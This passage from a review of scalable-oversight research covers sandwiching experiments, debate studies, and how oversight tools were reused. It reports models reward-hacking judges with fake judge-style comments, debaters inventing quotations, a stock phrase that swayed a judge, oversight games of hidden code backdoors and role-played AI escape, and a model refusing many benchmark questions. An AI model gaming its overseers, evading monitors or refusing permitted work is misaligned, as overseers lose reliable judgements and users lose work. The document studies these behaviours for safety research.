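| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |

The real gap is probably smaller than the one in the first column. The experts who answered the questions had also written them and their checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This removed many of the questions that are easy for models. On general quality, which doesn't depend on the checklist, Fable 5 was only slightly behind.

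But graders ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers on 74% of the 33 questions, and that comparison doesn't depend directly on the checklist either. The experts probably still led in August. Their lead may be smaller now, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and the models in the comparison worked without tools or files.

In mathematics, models have caught up with some of the best young contestants. Margondai and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems ran for days. A year later, another of the company's models reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

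Some tests now contain problems that no expert could solve when the test was written. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a set of mathematics problems that people had tried and failed to solve. A sandwiching experiment on such a problem would have no expert who knew the answer. But a solution would be easier to check than most business advice, because Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions a program can test.

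The form of a task can matter as much as its subject. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, solved only 25% of a set of open-ended research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI had another model grade the answers because grading them all would have been too much work for experts. The time allowed matters too. Margondai and colleagues cite 2025 results on research-engineering tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the comparison shows that one model can do better or worse than the same experts on the same kind of work.

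### When the gap was open

The table gives the main dates for each testbed. A blank threshold means that the researchers didn't test the relevant group of people.

| Testbed | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020: GPT-3, 43.9%; Mechanical Turk workers, 34.5%. November 2022: Anthropic's chatbot, 65.6%; careful individuals, 57.2% | December 2023: Gemini Ultra, 90.0% using 32 attempts; expert estimate, 89.8%. September 2024: o1-preview, 92.3% with one attempt | *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*; Bowman and colleagues; *Gemini*; OpenAI |
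| QuALITY | November 2022: Anthropic's chatbot, 66.9%; readers with five minutes, 48.6% | Not shown: best listed model, 83.1% (September 2024); three readers without a time limit, 93.5% | Bowman and colleagues; NYU MLL |
| GPQA | November 2023: GPT-4, 39%; people from other fields, 34% (full set) | September 2024: o1, 77.3%; PhD holders, 69.7% (Diamond) | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*; OpenAI; *s1* |
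| Bugs in code | Mid-2024: raters preferred ChatGPT's and CriticGPT's reviews to those of paid reviewers over 80% of the time | – | McAleese and colleagues |
| Hard diagnoses | – | 2025: Microsoft's system, 80–85.5%; generalist physicians without a search engine, 20% | Margondai and colleagues |
| Executive decisions | – | Not passed by August 2026: Fable 5, 56.9%; experts, 92.4% | Arnal and colleagues |

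The dates of the diagnosis and business results are publication dates, and an earlier model may have outperformed the same people without anyone testing it.

In 2022, models were barely at the stage where they beat their overseers but not experts. Anthropic's chatbot outperformed typical individuals on MMLU but not a small group of them, and on QuALITY the researchers had to limit people's reading time. By 2024, models were clearly at that stage on some tasks. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on GPQA Diamond, about 19 points below the PhD holders and well above people from other fields. In programming, models had overtaken the people who supervised them, though stronger programmers could presumably still catch their mistakes. But by September, models had caught up with the PhD holders on GPQA, less than a year after passing the non-experts.

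By May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was calling the usual recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. The recipe called for text tasks that have easily graded answers and that experts can do in a few hours but models can't. MMLU and GPQA fit this description, and such tasks are also convenient for sandwiching experiments. Epoch AI suggested giving up at least one of the recipe's features, for example by using images, longer tasks or answers that are hard to grade.

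Some tasks on which people still beat models are unsuitable for sandwiching. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models were right about 40% of the time, and a few informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. An ordinary person is already better than the model at this task and doesn't need its help, so the model hasn't passed the lower threshold.

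A natural gap now requires a task on which experts still do better than the model and less qualified people do worse. Executive decisions are a plausible example, although Arnal and colleagues didn't measure how well people without business experience would do. Advice on such decisions is also close to the fuzzy tasks that interested Cotra in 2021. But the experts' final check is slow and not very reliable. A computer can mark a GPQA answer instantly, while an expert needed about five hours to grade the six models' answers to one EuroExec question. The two experts who graded each question agreed only moderately on how to rank the answers, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

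## Oversight experiments with models at or above expert level

If the argument for waiting is right, oversight experiments should become more informative once models know the answers and can argue for them. By 2025, researchers had such models for many test tasks. Their results mostly support the prediction when the judge is a weaker model. The results with human judges are less clear, because the studies are small and people still make many of the mistakes they made with weaker models. Few researchers compared their models with human experts on the same questions, so models that were stronger than their judges were not necessarily stronger than an expert.

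### How success falls as the ability gap grows

Most oversight experiments test only one or two gaps in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT matched models of many strengths against each other in four games. In each game, one model plays the overseer and another tries to get past it.

| Game | The overseer's task | As models became stronger | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
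|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side without seeing the source text | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both roles improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both roles improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improved, escapers hardly changed | 9.4% |

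The researchers used wins and losses to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in each game. If G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. The gap in the table is in general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The effect of this gap on a game depends on how quickly skill in each role rises with general ability, and on which role is easier.

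The success rates also assume that oversight can proceed in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the overseer's role is easier by 400 points, and skill rises one for one with general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps the overall rate falls to 56%, so adding steps does not always help.

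Nobody carried out such a chain. The percentages come from curves fitted to the games, and the researchers considered only equal steps, so a plan with unequal steps might do better. Some of the games are loose substitutes for the real problem. In the backdoor code game, for example, stronger models won more often because they were better at producing a working backdoor, but they were no better at hiding it.

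The study puts the argument for waiting in measurable terms. In a simple counting game, the weakest models often broke the rules, and slightly more capable ones played no better. Skill then rose steadily with general ability until models played perfectly, then stayed flat. An experimenter who had tested only models on the first flat stretch would have concluded that ability made no difference. Finding where that stretch ends requires testing several models, including weak ones.

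Khan's team found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In this debate experiment, stronger debaters made little difference, and accuracy depended mainly on the judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well they could judge an argument.

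### Debate as a source of training rewards

Developers would probably use debate mainly to decide which of a model's answers to reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this use on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and found that debate helped three of five pairs of models. The critic could agree with the solution, so no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its own solution without a critic.

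In the three successful pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting right ones about as often as before. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right solutions would, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

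This partly reverses a 2024 finding by Google DeepMind researchers that debate had no consistent advantage when the adviser could choose which answer to defend. The three pairs that benefited in 2026 were the most capable ones tested, as we would expect if the argument for waiting is right. But two of them worked on the logic puzzles, which were much harder than the programming problems, so the 2026 study can't fully separate the effect of the models' ability from that of the task's difficulty.

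Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics, that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of ability. This is a different reason to wait from the one Bowman gave in 2023, which was that the debaters were too weak. It is also less reassuring, because developers can replace a model judge with a better one, but the people who will eventually have to supervise these models won't improve as quickly.

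Those experiments produced verdicts but didn't train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right, and its verdicts were the only measure of correctness used in training. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

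When the judge saw only the solution, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking), and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. For example, it inserted comments made to look like the judge's in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

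In the debate version, a critic tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The same model played both roles and learned from both. The best accuracy it reached on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the answer key. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

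In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every time because the judge found its long criticisms convincing. The researchers had to limit these to 150 words, and they think a trained debater will exploit its judge unless something restrains it. Anthropic had seen much the same problem with a weaker model nearly three years earlier, in 2023, when Claude 2 learned a stock phrase that swayed its judge, but the work with that model had not shown the benefit.

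NYU's 2024 study found little sign that debaters' replies matter, and the DeepMind team found none with its normal judge. But when the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, letting the solver reply kept the verdicts more accurate and improved the solver's answers. The debates fell short of what proponents of the method had hoped for. The critic invented quotations, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

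In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic directly. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. So a debater may know the answer and still fail to convince the judge. These experiments all used mathematics, where a right answer is easy to recognise. The researchers list tasks without a clear answer among the next things to try.

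### People judging stronger models

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

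| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

This resembles the 2023 result with student debaters, in which human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. It goes further in that AI systems did the arguing and had no hidden story to quote. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so people who had guessed again would have improved too. The group's final score corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, which isn't clearly better than guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

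The votes are more encouraging, and they take little effort because they require no discussion. When participants did discuss the question after reading the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%. Confidence somewhat predicted who was right. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident. The most confident judges had also been overconfident in 2022 and 2023, so a more capable debater doesn't seem to fix this.

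The effect of debate varied widely among model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Model judges did better than people in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time, while models imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. The two studies used different topics, debaters and judges, so the difference between their results is probably not a trend over time, but it does mean that neither kind of judge can safely replace the other.

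People can also choose a side for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), each debate tested a cognitive bias that favored one of the debaters. About 62% of judges sided with the favored debater, and few noticed anything wrong. Of the eight judges who said they had decided by looking for inconsistencies, only two sided with that debater. Eight people are too few to establish a remedy, but researchers could teach judges to look for inconsistencies and test whether it helps.

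Google DeepMind has also worked on helping people check facts. Its talk *Scalable Oversight* describes a sandwich with human raters at the bottom, an AI fact-checker in the middle and expert fact-checkers at the top. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that combining the AI's ratings with people's, based on the AI's confidence, was more accurate than using either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

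This repeats a finding from much weaker models and from people. In a 2022 NYU experiment, quotations from a story helped judges, but adding arguments to the quotations didn't. It also fits an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, who showed freelancers GPT-4's answer to a question before they researched it. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as those who saw one. The best two in this group scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, this may be luck, but it's also possible that seeing the answer first makes a good researcher worse.

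A review of 106 experiments on people working with AI found that the combination usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that still holds, human overseers will find it harder to add anything as models improve, whatever the oversight method.

None of these studies tested the most serious problem found in 2020, a long argument with an error that neither debater can locate. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, thinks later oversight experiments have been too small, or too weak in other ways, to detect it. He hopes for more debates with human participants and for sets of questions designed to provoke such arguments. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also wants mathematical guarantees, because experiments on current models may not be strong enough evidence that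 a system is safe. Waiting for stronger models has not yet resolved this problem, because few people have run the right experiment on them.

### Non-experts specifying software

Most of these tasks have one right answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to the fuzzy ones that interested Cotra. Someone who can't program wants a website but has only a rough idea of how to describe it, and the model has to write a detailed specification that matches what the person wants.

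Their method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each branch the model asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model uses each answer to revise the questions that follow. The researchers started from 37 real websites and had a model write a specification of each, which served as the user's hidden wishes. They then counted how many of the listed requirements appeared in the new specification:

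| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when comparing the tree with ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking no questions at all. The improvement was 19% against Google's own coding tool and only about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the best specifications left out a third of what the user wanted, so the researchers' description of them as "expert-level" seems generous.

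In the main experiment, another model played the user and a third graded the results, though the researchers checked both against people. A simulated user with the complete specification probably has clearer preferences than a real customer. Still, the result is more favourable to splitting up a problem than Ought's 2018 relay experiment. A capable model can keep track of the whole plan while the person answers one small question at a time, something no player in Ought's relay could do for the others.

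### What can replace the expert

In all these experiments, the researchers had an answer key or a list of requirements, which works only as long as someone or something can supply one. Cotra considered this problem in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and suggested three ways to go beyond sandwiching: helping both groups of people, using hindsight, and inspecting the model's internals.

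One approach is to give experts the same assistance as the less capable group. If laypeople and doctors start far apart but agree once both have help, the method may not depend much on what the overseer knew beforehand. However, they could also agree because one persuasive model misled both groups in the same way. In related work, DeepMind's fact-checking team hopes its methods will improve experts' ratings as well as those of ordinary raters, since developers may come to rely more on experts.

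Hindsight has developed further. Instead of waiting years to see whether a prediction came true, researchers can sometimes rewind a simulated world and try again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had AI agents handle refunds, recalls and stock for an imaginary online shop. When an agent failed, another model picked the step where things had gone wrong and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the shop to that moment, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times from its original action, and calculated:

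score = success rate with the correction − success rate without it

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the correction and one of five without it, the score is 60 percentage points. Subtracting the success rate without the correction matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt even without help. This score doesn't require an expert to identify the mistaken step or a model to judge the explanation.

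The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points at diagnosing 62 failures afterwards. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. This difference would not have shown up in an experiment where overseers only reviewed finished work.

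Replay only works in environments that researchers can restore exactly, which rules out most medical or business decisions. It also doesn't fully remove the need for an answer key, because a program still needed the correct refund. The agents were small models making unintentional mistakes, so the overseers were often more capable than the models they supervised.

Cotra's third suggestion, looking inside the model, is now partly possible. But the tools Anthropic uses to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested don't show whether its answers are right.

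Mathematics has a better substitute than any of the three. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and it doesn't have to be more capable than the model that found the proof. AI companies now publish some of their models' proofs in a form these programs can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person still has to make sure the formal statement means the same as the original question. That is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof.

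That paper also considers how a person can check a model's work with small random tests. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices. The person can test the result against a randomly chosen column of zeros and ones, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong result passes this test at most half the time, so the chance that it passes five independent tests is at most 1 in 32. This holds however clever or dishonest the model is, provided the person makes no mistakes. But people make mistakes, so each extra test also adds a chance of rejecting a correct result.

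Random checks are much less useful when an error is confined to one place. If a conference schedule must meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one, a person would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. The long physics arguments that were too hard for OpenAI's judges in 2020 were more like the schedule than the multiplication, since one bad step could ruin the whole argument.

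When no program can check a piece of research, the best available judges may be people who have already worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that humans had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the researchers who had already answered the questions rejected both results. This method still depends on experts, and it works only as long as someone has already studied the question. It is closer to Cotra's original sandwiching proposal than to her ideas for going beyond it.

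A capable model also makes it harder to choose what to measure, since a judge who simply believes it will usually be right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying:

advantage of honesty = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

Here p₁ is how strongly the judge believes the model when it argues for the true answer, and p₂ is the same measure when it argues for the false one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. The advantage is zero for the judge who believes everything, however accurate the model is.

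Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test of oversight methods on 100 school-level mathematics problems. Debate gave honesty a larger advantage than the other methods they tried, while letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than having the judge decide alone. The researchers still had to know the right answers to tell a model which side to argue. They also had to assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies for its own reasons.

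## Which early tools and practices were reused

Cotra expected practice on existing models to produce tools and know-how that researchers would reuse on more capable ones. By late 2026, researchers had had more than five years to do this. Citations alone don't show reuse, because researchers often cite work they never use. A later team taking over an earlier team's questions, data, scoring rule or procedure is better evidence, as is a company's description of its own methods.

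| Item | Early use | Latest known use | Main later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback pipeline | Reddit summaries, 2020 | Anthropic's models, 2026 | Commercial products |
| Screening and training raters | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022; standard advice by 2024 | Commercial products |
| Sandwiching | Exam questions and stories, 2022 | Website specifications, 2026 | Oversight research |
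| QuALITY as a debate task | Written arguments, 2022 | Debate training, 2024 | Oversight research, until other tasks replaced it |
| Consultancy | Student debaters, 2023 | Code and logic problems, 2026 | Oversight research, in a revised form |
| Gap recovered | Weak-to-strong training, 2023 | Weak-to-strong training, 2026 | Oversight research |
| Model-written critiques | Summaries, 2022 | Training on mathematics, 2026 | Oversight research and probably products |
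| Debate software | OpenAI's web game, 2018 | New library, 2025 | Mostly dropped |
| GPQA | Written for oversight, 2023 | Model rankings, 2026 | Ranking models |

### From summaries to chatbots

OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries led directly to its commercial assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The team included Christiano and others from the summary project, and it reused that project's method, including the penalty for diverging too far from the version trained only on examples.

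The method had to work on a much wider range of tasks. Only 4.2% of the requests used to train the reward model were for summaries. Even so, labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

Labellers had previously compared two summaries at a time, but Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model began to memorise them after a single pass through the data. Keeping the comparisons for each request together solved this and saved computing power. Cotra had expected low-level details like this to matter.

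OpenAI trained ChatGPT later in 2022 with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from small changes to data collection, and mixed the InstructGPT dataset into the new one. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. A similar problem had appeared in 2020, when length accounted for some of the summaries' apparent advantage.

The human feedback data turned out to be useful even without full RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained two InstructGPT models that it offered to customers, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, on the same data using a technique that wasn't technically RLHF.

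People were still choosing between models' answers in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It doesn't say how much of the training depended on these workers.

The pipeline's spread is the best evidence for Cotra's claim about infrastructure, but it did not solve the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its raters. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning among the reasons false answers were hard to fix.

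### Choosing and training raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. They trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They credited the summarisation study for this practice of working closely with contractors.

Within two years, such practices were standard advice. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes choosing labellers by how often they agree with researchers and naming the best "super raters". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) recommends clear instructions and screening, and describes the summarisation team's hands-on approach. These surveys show that the advice spread, but not how many companies learned it from OpenAI.

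It's also unclear how much the screening helped. Ouyang and colleagues asked a second group of labellers, who hadn't taken the test, to judge the finished models. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. But agreement doesn't measure how well labellers spot harmful answers or how sensitive they are to the preferences of different groups, which is what the test was meant to select for.

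Oversight researchers were less consistent in reusing what others had learned about recruiting people. OpenAI's debate team had given up on online workers in 2019, but the first NYU debate study relied on them in 2022. The NYU group screened its judges and hired university debaters only in its later studies. Apparently, either some teams didn't learn what others had found, or each team had to find out what suited its own experiment.

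### How much sooner human feedback arrived

Cotra guessed that Christiano brought the summarisation study forward by a year or so. Christiano later argued that someone would certainly have applied human feedback to language models once it mattered commercially. He believed that the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist, had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good.

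A critic replied that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other company pushing AI capabilities that had its own pipeline, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic overlooked DeepMind, which had hired people to rate the answers of Sparrow, its research chatbot. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to train language models on human feedback, had moved to DeepMind by then. The early pipelines therefore weren't independent inventions, and staff who changed companies probably took much of the know-how with them. This makes it more plausible that a small group brought the date forward, though it doesn't show by how much.

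Christiano had wanted ordinary human feedback mainly as a foundation for debate and for splitting up hard problems. He expected both to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and later said he had been wrong by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have let others build the pipeline when companies needed it and spent the time on methods better suited to small models.

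### Experimental designs and scoring rules

Sandwiching is one of the clearest cases of reuse within oversight research. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues explicitly adopted it for their experiment with people who wanted a website but couldn't program, assigning the same three roles Bowman and colleagues had described. They also used feedback from users to train the model that asked the questions, a step Bowman's team had left out. As scored by a model judge, websites built from the resulting specifications met 65.6% of the requirements, compared with 33.8% when the model asked no questions.

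Julian Michael proposed a further variation, specification sandwiching, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024. Someone describes what they want, perhaps badly, and an AI system helps them think it over and write a better description. They then look back and judge whether it really is better, so their later self takes the place of the expert. Michael admitted that a system could manipulate people into approving of the change, so researchers would have to work out when they can trust such a judgement.

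Something like sandwiching would probably have appeared without Cotra. The British study of medical advice had much the same design, and anyone testing whether a tool helps laypeople is likely to arrive at something similar. Cotra added the purpose, which was to find oversight methods that still work when no expert is available.

Researchers also adopted consultancy quickly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list five debate studies from 2023 and 2024 that used it as the comparison condition, but they think it was a poor choice. A judge who always hears both sides should do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side, so beating consultancy is weak evidence that debate is the best method available.

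Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, may not be a good substitute for RLHF, though Michael presents it as one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a simpler condition that is closer to how raters usually work, in which the judge reads one argument and can't ask questions. With a small model as judge, honesty had less of an advantage in consultancy than in the simpler condition. They suspect that the conversation gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. If people respond in the same way, the earlier studies overstated debate's advantage over ordinary human feedback. But debate also beat the simpler condition, and the test was small, with only one judge.

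In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reused consultancy, a three-year-old baseline in which a single adviser argues for an answer, with one important change. It let the adviser argue for its own answer, because making a model defend an answer it would reject can artificially weaken consultancy. Using the same baseline made studies easier to compare, but also repeated this weakness across studies. Researchers would have needed some one-sided comparison for debate anyway, and without consultancy they might have chosen a better or worse one.

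The gap-recovered measure has been reused less widely. Burns and colleagues used a version of it for weak-to-strong training in 2023, and Wen and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare human researchers with AI agents on the same kind of problem. Other teams have often chosen different measures. Zhou and colleagues, for example, say the gap between non-expert and expert supervision should be measured, but they report the share of requirements each specification met. The measure is also such simple arithmetic that anyone could have reinvented it in minutes, so early work could have helped mainly by getting everyone to use the same measure, which hasn't happened.

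### Two datasets that changed jobs

QuALITY became the usual testbed for debate. At least seven oversight studies used it between 2022 and 2024, at least five of them by Bowman or his colleagues at NYU. Michael explained that reusable settings for sandwiching are hard to find, and that hiding a story from the judge was a convenient substitute.

QuALITY came from research on reading, so it would have existed without any oversight work. Its reuse shows that oversight researchers could save effort by borrowing, which is a weaker point than Cotra's. Relying on it so heavily also narrowed the evidence for debate, since for several years most of the good results came from one kind of task.

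By 2026, some researchers were using different tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming and logic problems. The team wanted tasks in which the judge could see everything, and when they surveyed the available tests, they found that most were too easy or had unreliable answer keys.

David Rein and his colleagues wrote GPQA for oversight experiments, but it has mainly been used to rank models. Some oversight research did use it, including Google DeepMind's 2024 debate tests. But models outscored the experts less than a year after its release, which left little time for the experiments Bowman had planned.

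GPQA Diamond, a test written for judging answers that a layperson can't check, was still used to rank models in 2026. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI tested Anthropic's model on it that year. Fable 5 refused many of the questions. When Vals AI passed these to an older model, the combined score was 93.18%, but when it counted them as failures, the score was 55.56%. The test was therefore partly measuring how often the model's safeguards caused a refusal.

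The use of GPQA for ranking also seems to be ending. An online summary of Anthropic's results, jc-aiwiki, lists a score of 94.1% for Fable 5 and calls the test "saturated". Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1, three months later, has no section on GPQA among its capability tests.

Companies would probably have paid for a similar exam anyway, because models were getting close to the top score on MMLU. They had less reason to pay skilled people from other fields to try the questions with Google. Oversight researchers needed that step most, because those people usually failed, which showed that a careful overseer couldn't just look up the answers.

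### Software and transcripts

Evidence of reuse is weakest for code. In 2025, seven years after OpenAI put its debate game online, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wrote a new library called SOlib because they thought that earlier debate experiments didn't generalise to other oversight methods. A researcher writes a short description of a new method, then chooses the models and a set of questions with known answers. SOlib runs the same tests on every method.

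Rewriting such software has also become easier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, according to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. Cotra could hardly have counted on this in 2021, when she hoped for ready-made platforms that would let researchers collect good feedback at the push of a button. Old code is less valuable as a result, though a researcher still has to know what the software should do.

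Records of what people did are harder to replace than software. NYU's 2023 student debates took months to collect, and a year later the transcripts helped train Llama 3 8B to debate. A team starting from scratch in 2024 could have written a new debate program much faster than it could have repeated the debates.

### Critiques and AI-assisted review inside companies

OpenAI tested model-written critiques on summaries in 2022 and used them again in CriticGPT in 2024. By 2026, Google DeepMind was training a critic alongside the model it criticised. The later teams applied critiques to different tasks and trained the critics in new ways, so they reused the idea more than any particular tool. Companies would very likely have developed AI reviewers without the 2022 experiment, since human ratings are slow and expensive.

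The strongest evidence against Cotra's claim is that these methods may never have been used for the purpose she had in mind. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, companies have described several practices that come close.

OpenAI gave the people who wrote example conversations for ChatGPT suggestions from a model, which helped them write answers but not judge them. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was starting to bring similar models into its labelling work. This is the closest match to an oversight experiment, because OpenAI had already tested the method on contractors who supervised its models. However, the announcement is not evidence that the models came into routine use.

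In the original version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers, then produce the preference data for reinforcement learning. Toloka, a company that sells training data, reports that Anthropic still uses written principles to generate example conversations and rank answers. Anthropic called Constitutional AI an oversight method in 2023, so by its own definition it has been using one in production.

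The paper's statement therefore holds only under a stricter definition, which requires that a less capable overseer gets help judging a more capable model and that someone has checked that the verdicts are right. Debate meets the first condition by design, and experiments are supposed to check its verdicts. Constitutional AI mostly replaces the human judge with a model. Even under the stricter definition, the lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that nobody uses such protocols, since companies publish little about how they train their models.

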